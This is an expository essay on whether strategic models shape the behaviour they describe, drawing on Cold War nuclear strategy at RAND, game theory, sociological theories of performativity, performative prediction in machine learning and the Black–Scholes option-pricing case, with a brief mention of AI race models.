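# The Performativity of Strategic Models, from Cold War Nuclear Strategy to AI Races

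## Strategic models, nuclear deterrence and the people who built the theory

A strategic model is a simplified account, in mathematics or words, of how rivals choose when the result for each depends on what the others do. Economists use such models to study firms that compete on price, and political scientists use them to study arms races between states. The people described in a strategic model can read it and may change what they do as a result, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Sociologists call this kind of effect performativity, meaning that the use of a theory alters what the theory describes.

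Suppose an analyst publishes a model of two hostile states, each able to build a new weapon. In the model, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build. Officials on both sides read it, conclude that the other side will go ahead, and order the weapon. The model may have predicted the race or helped to cause it, and three explanations would look much the same from outside. The analyst may have understood the situation correctly, and the states would have raced without the model. The officials may have been undecided until the model convinced them that their rivals had decided to build. Or they may have already chosen the weapon for another reason, such as pleasing a branch of the armed forces, and used the model to defend the budget.

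The Cold War is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether strategic models shape the behavior they describe, because the US government paid civilians for decades to think about nuclear conflict and has since opened many of its files. The same question now arises about models of competition to build powerful artificial intelligence.

### RAND and the civilian strategists

Much of the early work came from RAND. The US Army Air Forces created it as Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, hoping to keep the civilian scientists who had just helped win the Second World War. Its first assignment, according to RAND's *Our History*, was to design a satellite in three weeks. RAND left Douglas in 1948 to become an independent nonprofit, and its researchers in Santa Monica, California, were soon studying how two nuclear-armed powers might avoid a war. According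 to *American Heritage* magazine, most of the staff at the peak of the Cold War did little but think, talk, write and exchange memos about nuclear war.

Four names recur in the literature:

- Bernard Brodie was on RAND's senior staff from 1951 to 1966 and wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). INFORMS, the operations research society, in *Bernard Brodie at RAND*, repeats a common description of him as "the original nuclear strategist".
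- Albert Wohlstetter came to RAND from mathematical logic. He led a large study of where to base American bombers, which INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* counts among the major systems analyses of the period, and became known for asking how many of them would survive a surprise attack.
- Herman Kahn reached the general public with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), then left to co-found the Hudson Institute, another research organisation. He was one model for the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, as INFORMS notes in *Herman Kahn at RAND*.
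- Thomas Schelling, an economist, spent only a year at RAND, in 1959. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated war, threats and arms control as forms of bargaining, and in 2005 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann.

Behind them stood the mathematician John von Neumann, who with the economist Oskar Morgenstern had written the founding text of game theory in 1944.

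### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's best action depends on what they expect the others to do. Schelling called these "games of strategy" to distinguish them from games of skill and games of chance. The participants, called players, may be people, firms or governments. A payoff is the value a player puts on an outcome. Theorists assume that players calculate coolly from a consistent set of values. Schelling defended this assumption by arguing that it helps to produce theory, and wrote that one could judge later whether the theory resembled real behaviour or caricatured it.

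In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Early game theorists had a satisfying solution for such games, but Schelling pointed out that hardly any international conflict is zero-sum, since both sides can lose a war. John Strachey, a British politician writing a book on disarmament and arms control, told Schelling that he had not grasped that conflict and common interest could belong to a single structure until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling, who recalled this in the preface to the 1980 edition, had thought the idea too elementary to need saying.

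The most famous game of this mixed kind is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects under separate questioning. Here are two states that can each hold back or race, with payoffs invented for illustration (A's comes first in each pair, and higher is better):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 4 each if both had held back. This result is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone.

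Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, reports that von Neumann saw the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma in which the competitive move was a nuclear attack, and that he thought the only defensible policy was to attack at once. Neither government launched such an attack in four decades. Field blames the theory's failure on its assumption that players care only about themselves, and notes that in laboratory versions of the game a fair number of people cooperate even when they play only once. A simpler explanation may be that the payoffs were wrong. Attacking a peaceful rival first is the better choice only if it leaves the attacker better off than peace would, which is doubtful when the rival can still hit back.

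The game in the table becomes a stag hunt if a state that races against a restrained rival gets 3 instead of 5, so that winning the race is worth less than mutual restraint. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds, and racing is better when it is below. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and the players' beliefs about each other tip them towards one or the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, such beliefs don't change the best move. A published forecast that everyone will race could therefore influence behaviour more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, at least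 among players who calculate this way.

An AI race model is a strategic model of developers or states competing to build powerful AI first, usually with a choice between moving fast and taking care. It can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or another game, depending on the payoffs its author assigns.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an action would not be in its own interest. Schelling described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the skilful non-use of force, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The threat must be believable. It must also come with an implicit promise not to punish the opponent if it complies, because an opponent that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

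Nuclear planners first want to know what would survive an attack. A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, but "first-strike capability" usually has a narrower meaning. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Robert McNamara (1967), the US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, used it to mean the ability to eliminate the victim's means of retaliation, since any state with a bomb and a way to deliver it can literally attack first. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. According to Gavin's *Beyond Deterrence*, the main proposition of deterrence theory is that nobody is likely to try to conquer a state whose nuclear weapons would survive, because the attacker could itself be annihilated.

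Assured destruction is the ability to inflict a set level of damage on the attacker's society after being struck first. According to Field, McNamara and President Kennedy decided that destroying a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough. In the 1967 speech, McNamara calculated that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy more than a third of the population and half of industry. American forces on alert then carried more than 2,200 weapons.

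Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear ones, while countervalue means aiming them at cities and industry. In his "No Cities" speech, McNamara (1962) favoured counterforce, and made the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population", the goal in a nuclear war. Counterforce is in one respect more humane, but it also threatens the weapons the other side relies on for retaliation. Schelling warned that too great a capacity for surprise attack might lead an enemy to strike first for fear of being disarmed. This situation has the form of a stag hunt, because neither side wants war but each would rather start one than be attacked first.

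A state's posture consists of all these choices: the forces it has, how it deploys them and how it plans to use them. Vipin Narang, a political scientist quoted in *Nuclear Posture definitions*, CEDA Debate's compilation for American college debaters, also includes who has the authority to order their use.

Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, described a small game from RAND in which two sides, Blue and Red, must each aim most of their weapons at either the other's forces or its cities. If both choose forces, they come out about even. If one chooses forces and the other chooses cities, the first suffers catastrophe and the second is in a fairly good position. If both choose cities, both are destroyed. Blue therefore does better by choosing cities if Red chooses forces, and loses nothing by choosing cities if Red also chooses cities. The same reasoning applies to Red, so both choose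 cities and any war ends in mutual destruction. Dalkey noted that analysts had used arguments of this type to present nuclear war as irrational and hence unlikely, and also to "demonstrate" that a war, if it came, would destroy everyone.

Dalkey then let each side divide its weapons between the two kinds of target, and assumed that each further loss would matter more to it as the damage neared a catastrophic level. In his symmetrical example, the game now had an equilibrium in which each side assigned 0.375 of its effort to counterforce and neither suffered catastrophic damage. He did not claim that a real war would go this way, and he called his payoffs a probable oversimplification of what nations want. But a modest change in the players' assumed preferences had turned certain ruin into a stable and survivable result, which is a reason to ask where the payoffs in any strategic model came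 from.

### Game theory and systems analysis

Most of the RAND studies that compared actual bombers, bases and missiles used systems analysis, the costing and comparison of alternative forces, rather than game theory. But RAND is so closely associated with game theory that it is easy to credit the theory with other kinds of work. INFORMS, for instance, describes Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* as treating nuclear strategy as an application of game theory.

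Systems analysis grew out of the operational research of the Second World War, when scientists worked out how to coordinate radar with fighter aircraft in the Battle of Britain, or how destroyers should search for submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They took the equipment as given and looked for the best way to use it. After the war, as Wohlstetter (1968) recounts in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, analysts moved on to longer-term decisions about which forces to buy for the coming decade and how much to spend on protecting them instead of adding to them. They set an objective, listed alternatives, sometimes invented new ones, and estimated what each would cost and how it would fare against various enemy attacks.

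McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on strategic forces for the 1968 budget contains a neat example. It compares Minuteman II, a missile in a fixed underground silo, with Polaris A-3, a missile on a submarine. The figures are ten-year costs, in millions of dollars, for each thousand pounds of payload:

| | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 4.5 | 14.2 |
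| On alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Surviving a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Surviving a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

Minuteman costs less than a third as much as Polaris on the first line but nearly twice as much on the last, because a heavy attack would destroy most of the silos and leave the submarines unharmed. So the better purchase depends on the attack one expects. The calculation needs no game theory, because the analyst fixes the two sizes of attack in advance instead of solving for the attack that a clever opponent would choose. Elsewhere in the memorandum, McNamara did consider Soviet reactions, using budgets and judgement. He estimated that the missiles and defences that worried him would cost Moscow about $30 billion over five years, and considered how American forces could close off cheaper routes.

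"Contrary to current legend", Wohlstetter wrote, studies of this sort had made "little or no use of game theory". They used differential equations that an analyst could solve on a slide rule, computer simulations with random draws, and much elementary arithmetic, all resting on laborious research into aircraft ranges, base rights and costs. One might discount his testimony because he was defending his own trade. Dalkey's is harder to discount, because he wanted RAND to give game theory a second chance. He recalled that after a large early effort on the theory and its military uses, enthusiasm faded fairly quickly and military applications "died down to a trickle". Games with realistic military content proved too hard to compute. Worse, nuclear war was not zero-sum, and the solutions for other games usually required some cooperation between the players, which seemed out of place in a war.

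They did not stop altogether, and by 1964 Dalkey and his colleagues were testing a highly simplified war game that could run about 25,000 pairs of strategies in two minutes and discard every strategy that another one beat or matched in all circumstances. No more than six strategies survived on either side. They planned to pass the survivors on to more detailed simulations, since Dalkey regarded a game's results as hypotheses that needed testing.

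Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, reports that game models were widely used among strategic analysts and scholars of international relations, enough to provoke a backlash from Morgenstern. This is compatible with Wohlstetter's guess that games played a much larger part in academic writing on conflict than in studies meant to settle a particular decision. Schelling wrote in 1960 that the promise of game theory in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled", though it had helped to frame problems and clarify concepts. Twenty years later he recalled that a journal editor, worried about intimidating readers, had made him cut a few two-by-two tables from an article on arms control, which left the reasoning in slightly tortured prose.

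That anecdote shows why the theory's effects are hard to trace. An official could absorb the logic of a game without seeing a table, or arrive at it without help from a theorist. Gavin, a historian, points to the opposite mistake, made by past scholars who used deductive theories about what states should do to explain what states did. He treats the history of ideas about nuclear weapons and the history of decisions about them as separate subjects whose connection has to be established from the record.

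## What it means for a model to be performative

We need to define a strategic model's influence before we can look for it in the Cold War record. The usual term, "performative", comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for sentences that do something instead of reporting something. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) takes several examples from Austin, including "I apologize" and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". A suitable person who says these words in suitable circumstances apologizes or makes a bet by saying them.

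Sociology has a related idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined it as a false picture of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. His other examples include two nations whose representatives believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Afterwards, the prophet can cite the war as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote, Merton called the opposite case, a prophecy that people defeat by reacting to it, a "suicidal prophecy".

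In 1998 the sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's word to economics as a whole, writing that it "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". Callon counted as economics every activity aimed at understanding, analysing or equipping markets, academic or not. On so wide a definition the claim is hard to deny. It is more doubtful how much power academic theories have, and MacKenzie, whose main case is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, divided the claim into grades. Here they are, with invented nuclear examples:

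| Grade | Definition | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People who take part in a process, or regulate it, use a theory or model of it. | Defence officials run a model of a missile exchange while preparing a budget. |
| Effective performativity | Their use of the model changes the process. | Because of the results, they buy submarines instead of silos. |
| Barnesian performativity | Their use of the model makes the process more like the model. | A model in which both sides buy counterforce missiles persuades one side to buy them, and the other follows. |
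| Counterperformativity | Their use of the model makes the process less like the model. | A model predicts a surprise attack on crowded bomber bases, so the air force disperses its bombers and an attack becomes less likely. |

Effective performativity is a kind of generic performativity. It includes Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity, in both of which using the model changes how accurate it is. MacKenzie notes that observers can in principle tell whether people use a model if they look at people's procedures and equipment as well as their words. A model's effect is harder to observe because it is a difference from what would have happened without the model.

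### Constituting and causing

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that none of these grades is performative in Austin's sense. Saying "I promise" in the right setting constitutes a promise rather than causing one. But a scholar can write an economic theory's pricing formula on a blackboard, before an audience that understands it perfectly, without changing any market. The formula changes a market only through ordinary cause and effect, when people learn it, trust it, build it into their calculations and trade on the results. A promise is also complete as soon as someone makes it, whereas Barnesian performativity requires only that the world become more like the model. Mäki argues that if using a theory to change things were enough, one would have to say that physics performs bridges.

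By then MacKenzie had renamed his strongest grade of performativity, which he used to call "Austinian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who wrote about beliefs that validate themselves. The difficulty remains under the new name, because one of Barnes's examples is money, which is money because people collectively treat it that way. Treating something as money seems closer to making a promise than to anything traders do with a formula.

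Austin distinguished what speakers do *in* saying something from what they bring about *by* saying it. Saying "I'd shoot you" is a threat, and the other person's alarm is an effect of that threat. Nuclear deterrence involves both. A president who announces that the United States will retaliate against an attack has made a threat, but whether it deters anyone depends on how another government reacts. Mäki finds the same mixture in markets, where contracts and agreements are genuine performatives within a longer causal chain. But the people who utter these performatives are traders, presidents and diplomats, and rarely theorists.

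MacKenzie's classification needs almost no change if "performs" means "causes", because he defines every grade by use and effect. The causal reading does rule out any suggestion that publishing a model could be enough to create the world it depicts. As Mäki points out, a theory that shapes its object can still describe it truly. Barnesian performativity even presupposes this, since the model becomes more accurate. The causal reading also gives historians something to look for. If a model changed a country's nuclear posture, particular people must have read it or been briefed on it, changed their minds or their procedures, and acted, and some of this should have left traces.

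### Prophecies, pretexts and true reports

A model and the world can come to agree in several other ways, including through Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. MacKenzie expected some readers to think Barnesian performativity was just a new name for this, and gave reasons for distinguishing the two. A self-fulfilling prophecy works through belief, but people can also build a model into a routine or a machine, where it has effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. A targeting office might apply a damage formula for years after everyone there had stopped believing in it. Merton's term also implies that the original belief was wrong or arbitrary, which MacKenzie did not want to say of option theory.

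Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, thinks the two ideas differ in substance, because a prophecy has to come true while a Barnesian model only has to come closer to the truth. He discusses 1981 experiments in which Marwell and Ames asked people to contribute to a shared good. A strict theory of self-interest predicts that they will give nothing. Most groups gave between 40 and 60 per cent of their resources, but economics graduate students gave only about 20 per cent. If their training caused the difference, it brought their behaviour closer to the theory without making the theory true. However, some later studies suggest that self-interested people are more likely to choose economics, which could also explain the difference.

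In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) argues that a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires a misunderstanding. At least some of those involved must take the outcome as evidence that the belief was already true, when the belief produced the outcome. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs classes the practice as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two governments that respect a limit on missiles only because each expects the other to do the same would be in a similar position.

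Most accurate beliefs are accurate because they are based on the facts. Biggs's test is to imagine a different belief and ask whether the outcome would have changed. Suppose a government reads an accurate report that its rival has 200 missiles, and builds shelters. This is ordinary persuasion, because the rival would have had those missiles even if nobody had read the report. But if the rival interprets the shelters as preparation for a first strike and adds 100 missiles, the report has helped to change the arsenal it accurately described.

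The same test exposes legitimation, in which people use a model to justify a decision they have reached on other grounds. Biggs applies the test to one of Merton's cases, the belief among white Americans that black Americans were intellectually inferior. He suspects that the belief was more a rationalisation of hatred and fear than the reason for denying them good schools. MacKenzie likewise allows that the use of economics may be "an empty gloss" on a process that would have had essentially the same outcome anyway. He says that Mirowski and Nik-Khah in effect suggest this about the celebrated use of game theory in American auctions of the communications spectrum. But a model used only as a justification can still change the outcome. For example, generals may already want a missile that Congress would refuse to pay for without an impressive model to support it.

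### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Economists worried about counterperformativity long before it had that name. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that invalidated it. Allowing for the public's reaction would not help, because the public would react to the corrected forecast too, and so on without end. Morgenstern illustrated this regress with two players trying to outguess each other, Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, as Holmes flees by train. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty expects him in Dover, but if Moriarty anticipates that, Holmes should stay on to Dover.

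Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954. They wrote the outcome as *y* = *R*(*ŷ*), where *ŷ* is the published forecast, *y* is what then happens and *R* is the public's response. A public forecast is correct if *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*). They showed that a correct forecast must exist if outcomes have an upper and a lower limit and *R* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

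Suppose a state plans to build 1,000 missiles, but its legislators, alarmed by a published forecast, cancel 1.5 missiles for each one forecast. If the forecast is *ŷ*, the state builds *R*(*ŷ*) = 1,000 − 1.5*ŷ* missiles, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of 300 is wrong because it leads the state to build 550, while a forecast of 400 is correct because it leads the state to build 400.

The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken it to mean that a forecaster who keeps revising a falsified forecast will eventually reach a correct one. In the missile example, a forecaster who starts at 300 and publishes each outcome as the next forecast gets 550, 175, about 738, zero and 1,000, and then alternates between zero and 1,000 forever, even though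 a forecast of 400 would have been correct. To find the right number directly, the forecaster would have to know the whole of *R*, including how far people believe forecasts, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

There may also be no correct forecast. If the legislators cancel the programme when the forecast is 500 or more, and otherwise pay for all 1,000 missiles, any published forecast will be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

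Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since proved that forecasters can avoid this problem if they can randomise and need only be right on average, across whatever groups of cases they choose to check. An efficient procedure can always find such forecasts, however abruptly people respond. But the forecasts may be of little use. If a forecaster in the last example tosses a coin to choose between 499 and 500, the average outcome will be 500 missiles, almost exactly as forecast, but each forecast will be wrong by about 500.

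### Performative prediction

Perdomo's proof belongs to a branch of machine learning that began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The standard theory assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data, but many predictions in medicine do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment after a model predicts a patient's death, and how predicting a patient's return to hospital prompts follow-up care that prevents it.

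The new theory needs a few symbols:

- θ (theta) is the list of numbers that specifies a model.
- *z* is a single case, made up of the features *x* that the model uses and the outcome *y* that it predicts.
- *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases, meaning how often each kind occurs, once people act on the model θ.
- ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss, a penalty for the model's error on case *z*.
- Risk(θ, *D*) is the average loss of model θ on cases drawn from *D*.

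A model θ* is performatively stable if θ* = arg min Risk(θ, *D*(θ*)), where "arg min" means the θ that makes the risk smallest. This means that no other model fits the data produced by θ* better than θ* does. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), with each candidate scored on the data it would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that neither property implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. To check stability, one fits a new model to the data and sees whether it comes out the same, while checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

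Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. The feature *x* is either 1 or −1, the model's forecast of heads is ½ + θ*x*, and the true chance of heads is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*. The coin's bias without the forecast's influence is μ (mu), and ε (epsilon) is how strongly the forecast changes the chance of heads. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.12, ε = 0.25 and *x* is 1, the stable model forecasts a 66 per cent chance of heads, and heads comes up 66 per cent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 74 per cent, and heads comes up 68 per cent of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.221 against 0.224) because it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

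The theory fits nuclear strategy only loosely. In its basic form, it assumes that a model has the same effect regardless of what came before, but governments remember earlier models. Checking a model against the data also takes many cases, and the Cold War happened only once.

A stable model, or even an optimal one, may still be a bad one to publish. Suppose that the two states in the stag hunt, each of which will do what it expects the other to do, believe whatever forecast an analyst publishes. They will race if the analyst forecasts a race and hold back if the analyst forecasts restraint. Both forecasts are stable, and since neither ever errs, both are also optimal. The race forecast leaves each state with a payoff of 2 when it could have had 4, but the data will never reveal this because the loss measures only error. Perdomo notes that one can instead choose a loss that favours a particular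 outcome. But Fybish and Susnjak cite the philosopher Khosrowi's warning that values which shape a model in this way can undermine its credibility, and this analyst can steer the two states only as long as they believe the forecast.

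## Option pricing, the best-known case, and the evidence for and against it

The strongest evidence that a model made itself more accurate comes from the Chicago options market of the 1970s. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued that the Black–Scholes formula succeeded there because the market changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, and because traders used it to decide what to buy and sell, rather than because it described an existing pattern.

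### The formula and its test

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a fixed date. A put option gives the owner the right to sell. Suppose a share costs $100 and a one-month call has a strike price of $100. If the share rises to $110, the owner can buy it for $100 and make $10, less the price of the option. If the share falls, the owner lets the option lapse and loses only the price of the option.

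Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for that cost in 1973. Robert C. Merton, whose father wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, reached the same equation by another route. For a call on a share that pays no dividend, the formula is

*C* = *S* N(*d*₁) − *K* e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂)

where *d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*. The symbols are:

- *C* is the price of the call, *S* the price of the share and *K* the strike price.
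- *T* is the time left in years, and *r* is the interest rate on a riskless loan.
- σ (sigma) is the share's volatility, a measure of how widely its price moves in a year.
- N(*d*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *d*.

The idea behind it is that a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by holding some shares, paying for most of them with borrowed money, and continually adjusting the holding as the price moves. The option should cost the same as this holding. Otherwise traders could sell whichever was more expensive, buy the cheaper one and keep the difference without risk, which is called arbitrage. If volatility is 30 per cent and interest is zero, the option in the example is worth $3.45. The matching holding is $51.73 of shares, with $48.27 of the purchase price borrowed. The option's value does not depend on whether investors expect the share to rise.

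For this argument, Black and Scholes assumed that share prices follow a random walk in continuous time, that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow any fraction of a security's price at the riskless rate, and that there is no penalty for selling borrowed shares. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high, and the Federal Reserve's Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. People who lent shares to short sellers kept the sale proceeds as collateral, along with some or all of the interest.

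A trader can look up every number in the formula except the volatility so, as MacKenzie points out, there is no single theoretical price to compare with the market price. But a trader can run the formula backwards to find the option's implied volatility, which is the volatility that would produce the price someone paid. Since volatility belongs to the share and not to the option, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same figure. Suppose the call in the example trades at $3.45, which implies 30 per cent, while a call with a strike price of $110 trades at $0.98, which implies 35 per cent. The share cannot have two volatilities over the same month, so according to the formula the second option is overpriced relative to the first. At 30 per cent it would be worth $0.62.

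### Chicago in the 1970s

Option prices did not fit the formula well at first. Black and Scholes tested it on the small, informal New York market, using a broker's diaries, and found that options generally sold for more than the formula predicted. The mathematician Edward Thorp and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf had been exploiting such gaps for years by holding hedged combinations of stock and options much like those in the theory. They regularly earned far more than the riskless rate, which should have been impossible if the theory described the market.

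The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973. Traders exchanged 911 contracts on its first day, according to Howard Baker, who once ran the options division of the American Stock Exchange. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, found that early prices in Chicago were even further from the Black-Scholes formula than those in New York. MacKenzie reports that by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies had become too small to matter economically.

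He gives arbitrage as one of the reasons. Black sold printed sheets of theoretical prices, and market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell on their own account, used them to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. In the example, a market maker would sell the $110 call and buy the $100 call as a hedge. Selling lowers the first price and buying raises the second, which brings the two implied volatilities closer together. None of this required anyone to believe that share prices followed a random walk, and Black himself liked to list the formula's flaws.

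Regulators also brought borrowing conditions closer to those Black and Scholes had assumed. The holding in the example requires a loan of about 93 per cent of the value of the shares. If the buyer had to put up half the money, the loan could be at most $25.87. According to MacKenzie, the authorities let market makers buy their hedges entirely with borrowed money as long as their holdings stayed close to those the theory prescribed. He calls this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity". Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, reports a smaller concession, which cut the portion of the purchase that market makers had to fund themselves from 50 to 25 per cent and would have allowed a loan of $38.80. The two accounts may describe different stages of the relief.

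The theory may also have helped the exchange to survive. Many people had regarded options as gambling, and the exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that Black–Scholes had made the problem go away: "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options." This legitimation also brought the market closer to the busy, efficient one in the theory, because a respectable exchange attracted more trading. The evidence is one participant's recollection and judgement. Some of the other changes would probably have happened anyway, because computers and communications made trading cheaper and free-market campaigners had their own reasons for wanting fewer restrictions.

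The improvement in fit was hard to measure. The economist Mark Rubinstein obtained the exchange's own transaction records for the most thorough early tests. In one case, the price of Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50 while the same option on them traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. As MacKenzie recounts, Rubinstein had to average such prices, and he left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when traders had other reasons for their prices. Rubinstein had traded options himself and had good grounds for leaving out these periods, but they included some of the busiest trading of the day.

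### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones industrial average fell by 22.6 per cent. If volatility is 20 per cent a year, the standard deviation of a day's movement is about 1.3 per cent, so under the formula's assumptions a fall that large should effectively never happen. Since then, implied volatilities have differed systematically between strike prices, a pattern known as the volatility skew. Options that pay off in a steep fall have typically cost more than the price the formula gives using the volatility implied by other options on the same shares.

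MacKenzie uses this breakdown to answer the objection that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it. If so, he argues, the fit should have lasted. This may not settle the matter, because traders may have learned twice, first that the formula was a good guide in calm markets and then that it ignored crashes. MacKenzie does not think traders could have made just any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, he writes, people who bought at those prices would have kept losing money, and others would have exploited the error.

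The theory may also have helped to cause the crash, which would make this a case of counterperformativity. By 1987 many large investors used portfolio insurance, a way of limiting losses that came out of option theory. Instead of buying a put, a fund imitated one by selling shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as prices fell. The method works if the fund's sales do not move the market. When many funds sell at once, they push prices down and then have to sell more. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall this explains. If it explains a lot, people using the theory helped to destroy the conditions on which it depended. Otherwise, the failure was an ordinary error in a formula that did not allow for such an event.

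Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, goes further and denies that the model was ever self-fulfilling. He treats the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the economic theory behind the formula. This is convincing for share prices, because traders who used the formula to compare options could not make shares follow a smooth random walk, and a crash was always possible. But option prices did come closer to the formula for about a decade. MacKenzie had already conceded in 2003 that the theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true". Brisset's objection therefore weakens the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy more than it weakens MacKenzie's claim, which requires only that prices move towards the model.

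### Options in the 1870s

Mixon asked how people priced options a century before the formula existed. In most weeks from January 1873 to June 1875, a New York newspaper, the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, printed brokers' quotations for one-month options, which traders called "privileges". Each cost a standard $1 a share plus commission, and buyers and sellers negotiated the strike price. Mixon calculated the implied volatilities for 17 stocks, most of them railroads, and compared them with those of the 20 stocks whose options traded most on the Chicago exchange from 2001 to 2004.

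He looked for seven patterns that researchers had found in modern markets, and all seven were already there in the 1870s. Options on more volatile shares were more expensive. Implied volatility was usually higher than realised volatility (how much the share actually moved), tended to persist from week to week, and rose when the share price fell. It also tended to rise and fall together across different shares. There was also a skew, though it changed direction during the period, whereas the modern skew has kept the same direction since the 1990s. Prices therefore departed from the formula in these ways before the formula existed. This counts against the view that modern theory taught the market how to price options, but it arguably helps MacKenzie, since it makes the close fit of the later 1970s look like the exception. Even then the fit was imperfect, because Rubinstein found skews that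 changed direction over time.

The large difference was in the level of prices. The last two rows below are for a share with volatility of 30 per cent. The dollar figures come from applying the formula to the one-month option in the earlier example, which would cost $3.45 if implied volatility were also 30 per cent.

| | 1873–75 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average implied volatility | 49.7% | 43.1% |
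| Average realised volatility | 24.7% | 37.8% |
| Estimated implied volatility if the share's volatility is 30% | 54% | 36% |
| Price of the one-month option | $6.21 | $4.14 |

Mixon's nineteenth-century estimate is 45 per cent instead of 54 under more cautious assumptions, which still leaves a considerable fall. Option prices in the 1870s also responded more slowly to recent movements in the share price.

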